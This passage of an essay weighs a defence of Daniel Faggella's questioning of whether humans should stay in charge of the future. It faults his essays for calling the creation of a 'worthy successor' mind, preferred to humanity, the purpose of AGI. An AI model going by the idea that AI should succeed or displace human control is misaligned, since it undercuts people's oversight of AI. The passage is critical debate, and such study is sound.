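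The defender also worries that people who refused to ask the question would miss the dangers of humans staying in charge. Humans might cause enormous suffering among AIs without noticing, or might drift into a permanent dictatorship. The defender argues that people are left with an ideology once they stop asking questions, and that a liberal democracy that forbade this question would weaken its own foundations.

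This is a good defense of the interviews and symposia, where Faggella gave Carlsmith and Carson room to argue for keeping AI as a tool. It is a weaker defense of his essays. If the question of who or what should shape the future were open, "humanity" would be a possible answer, but Faggella defines a worthy successor as a mind that people would prefer to humanity, and he calls creating one the purpose of AGI.
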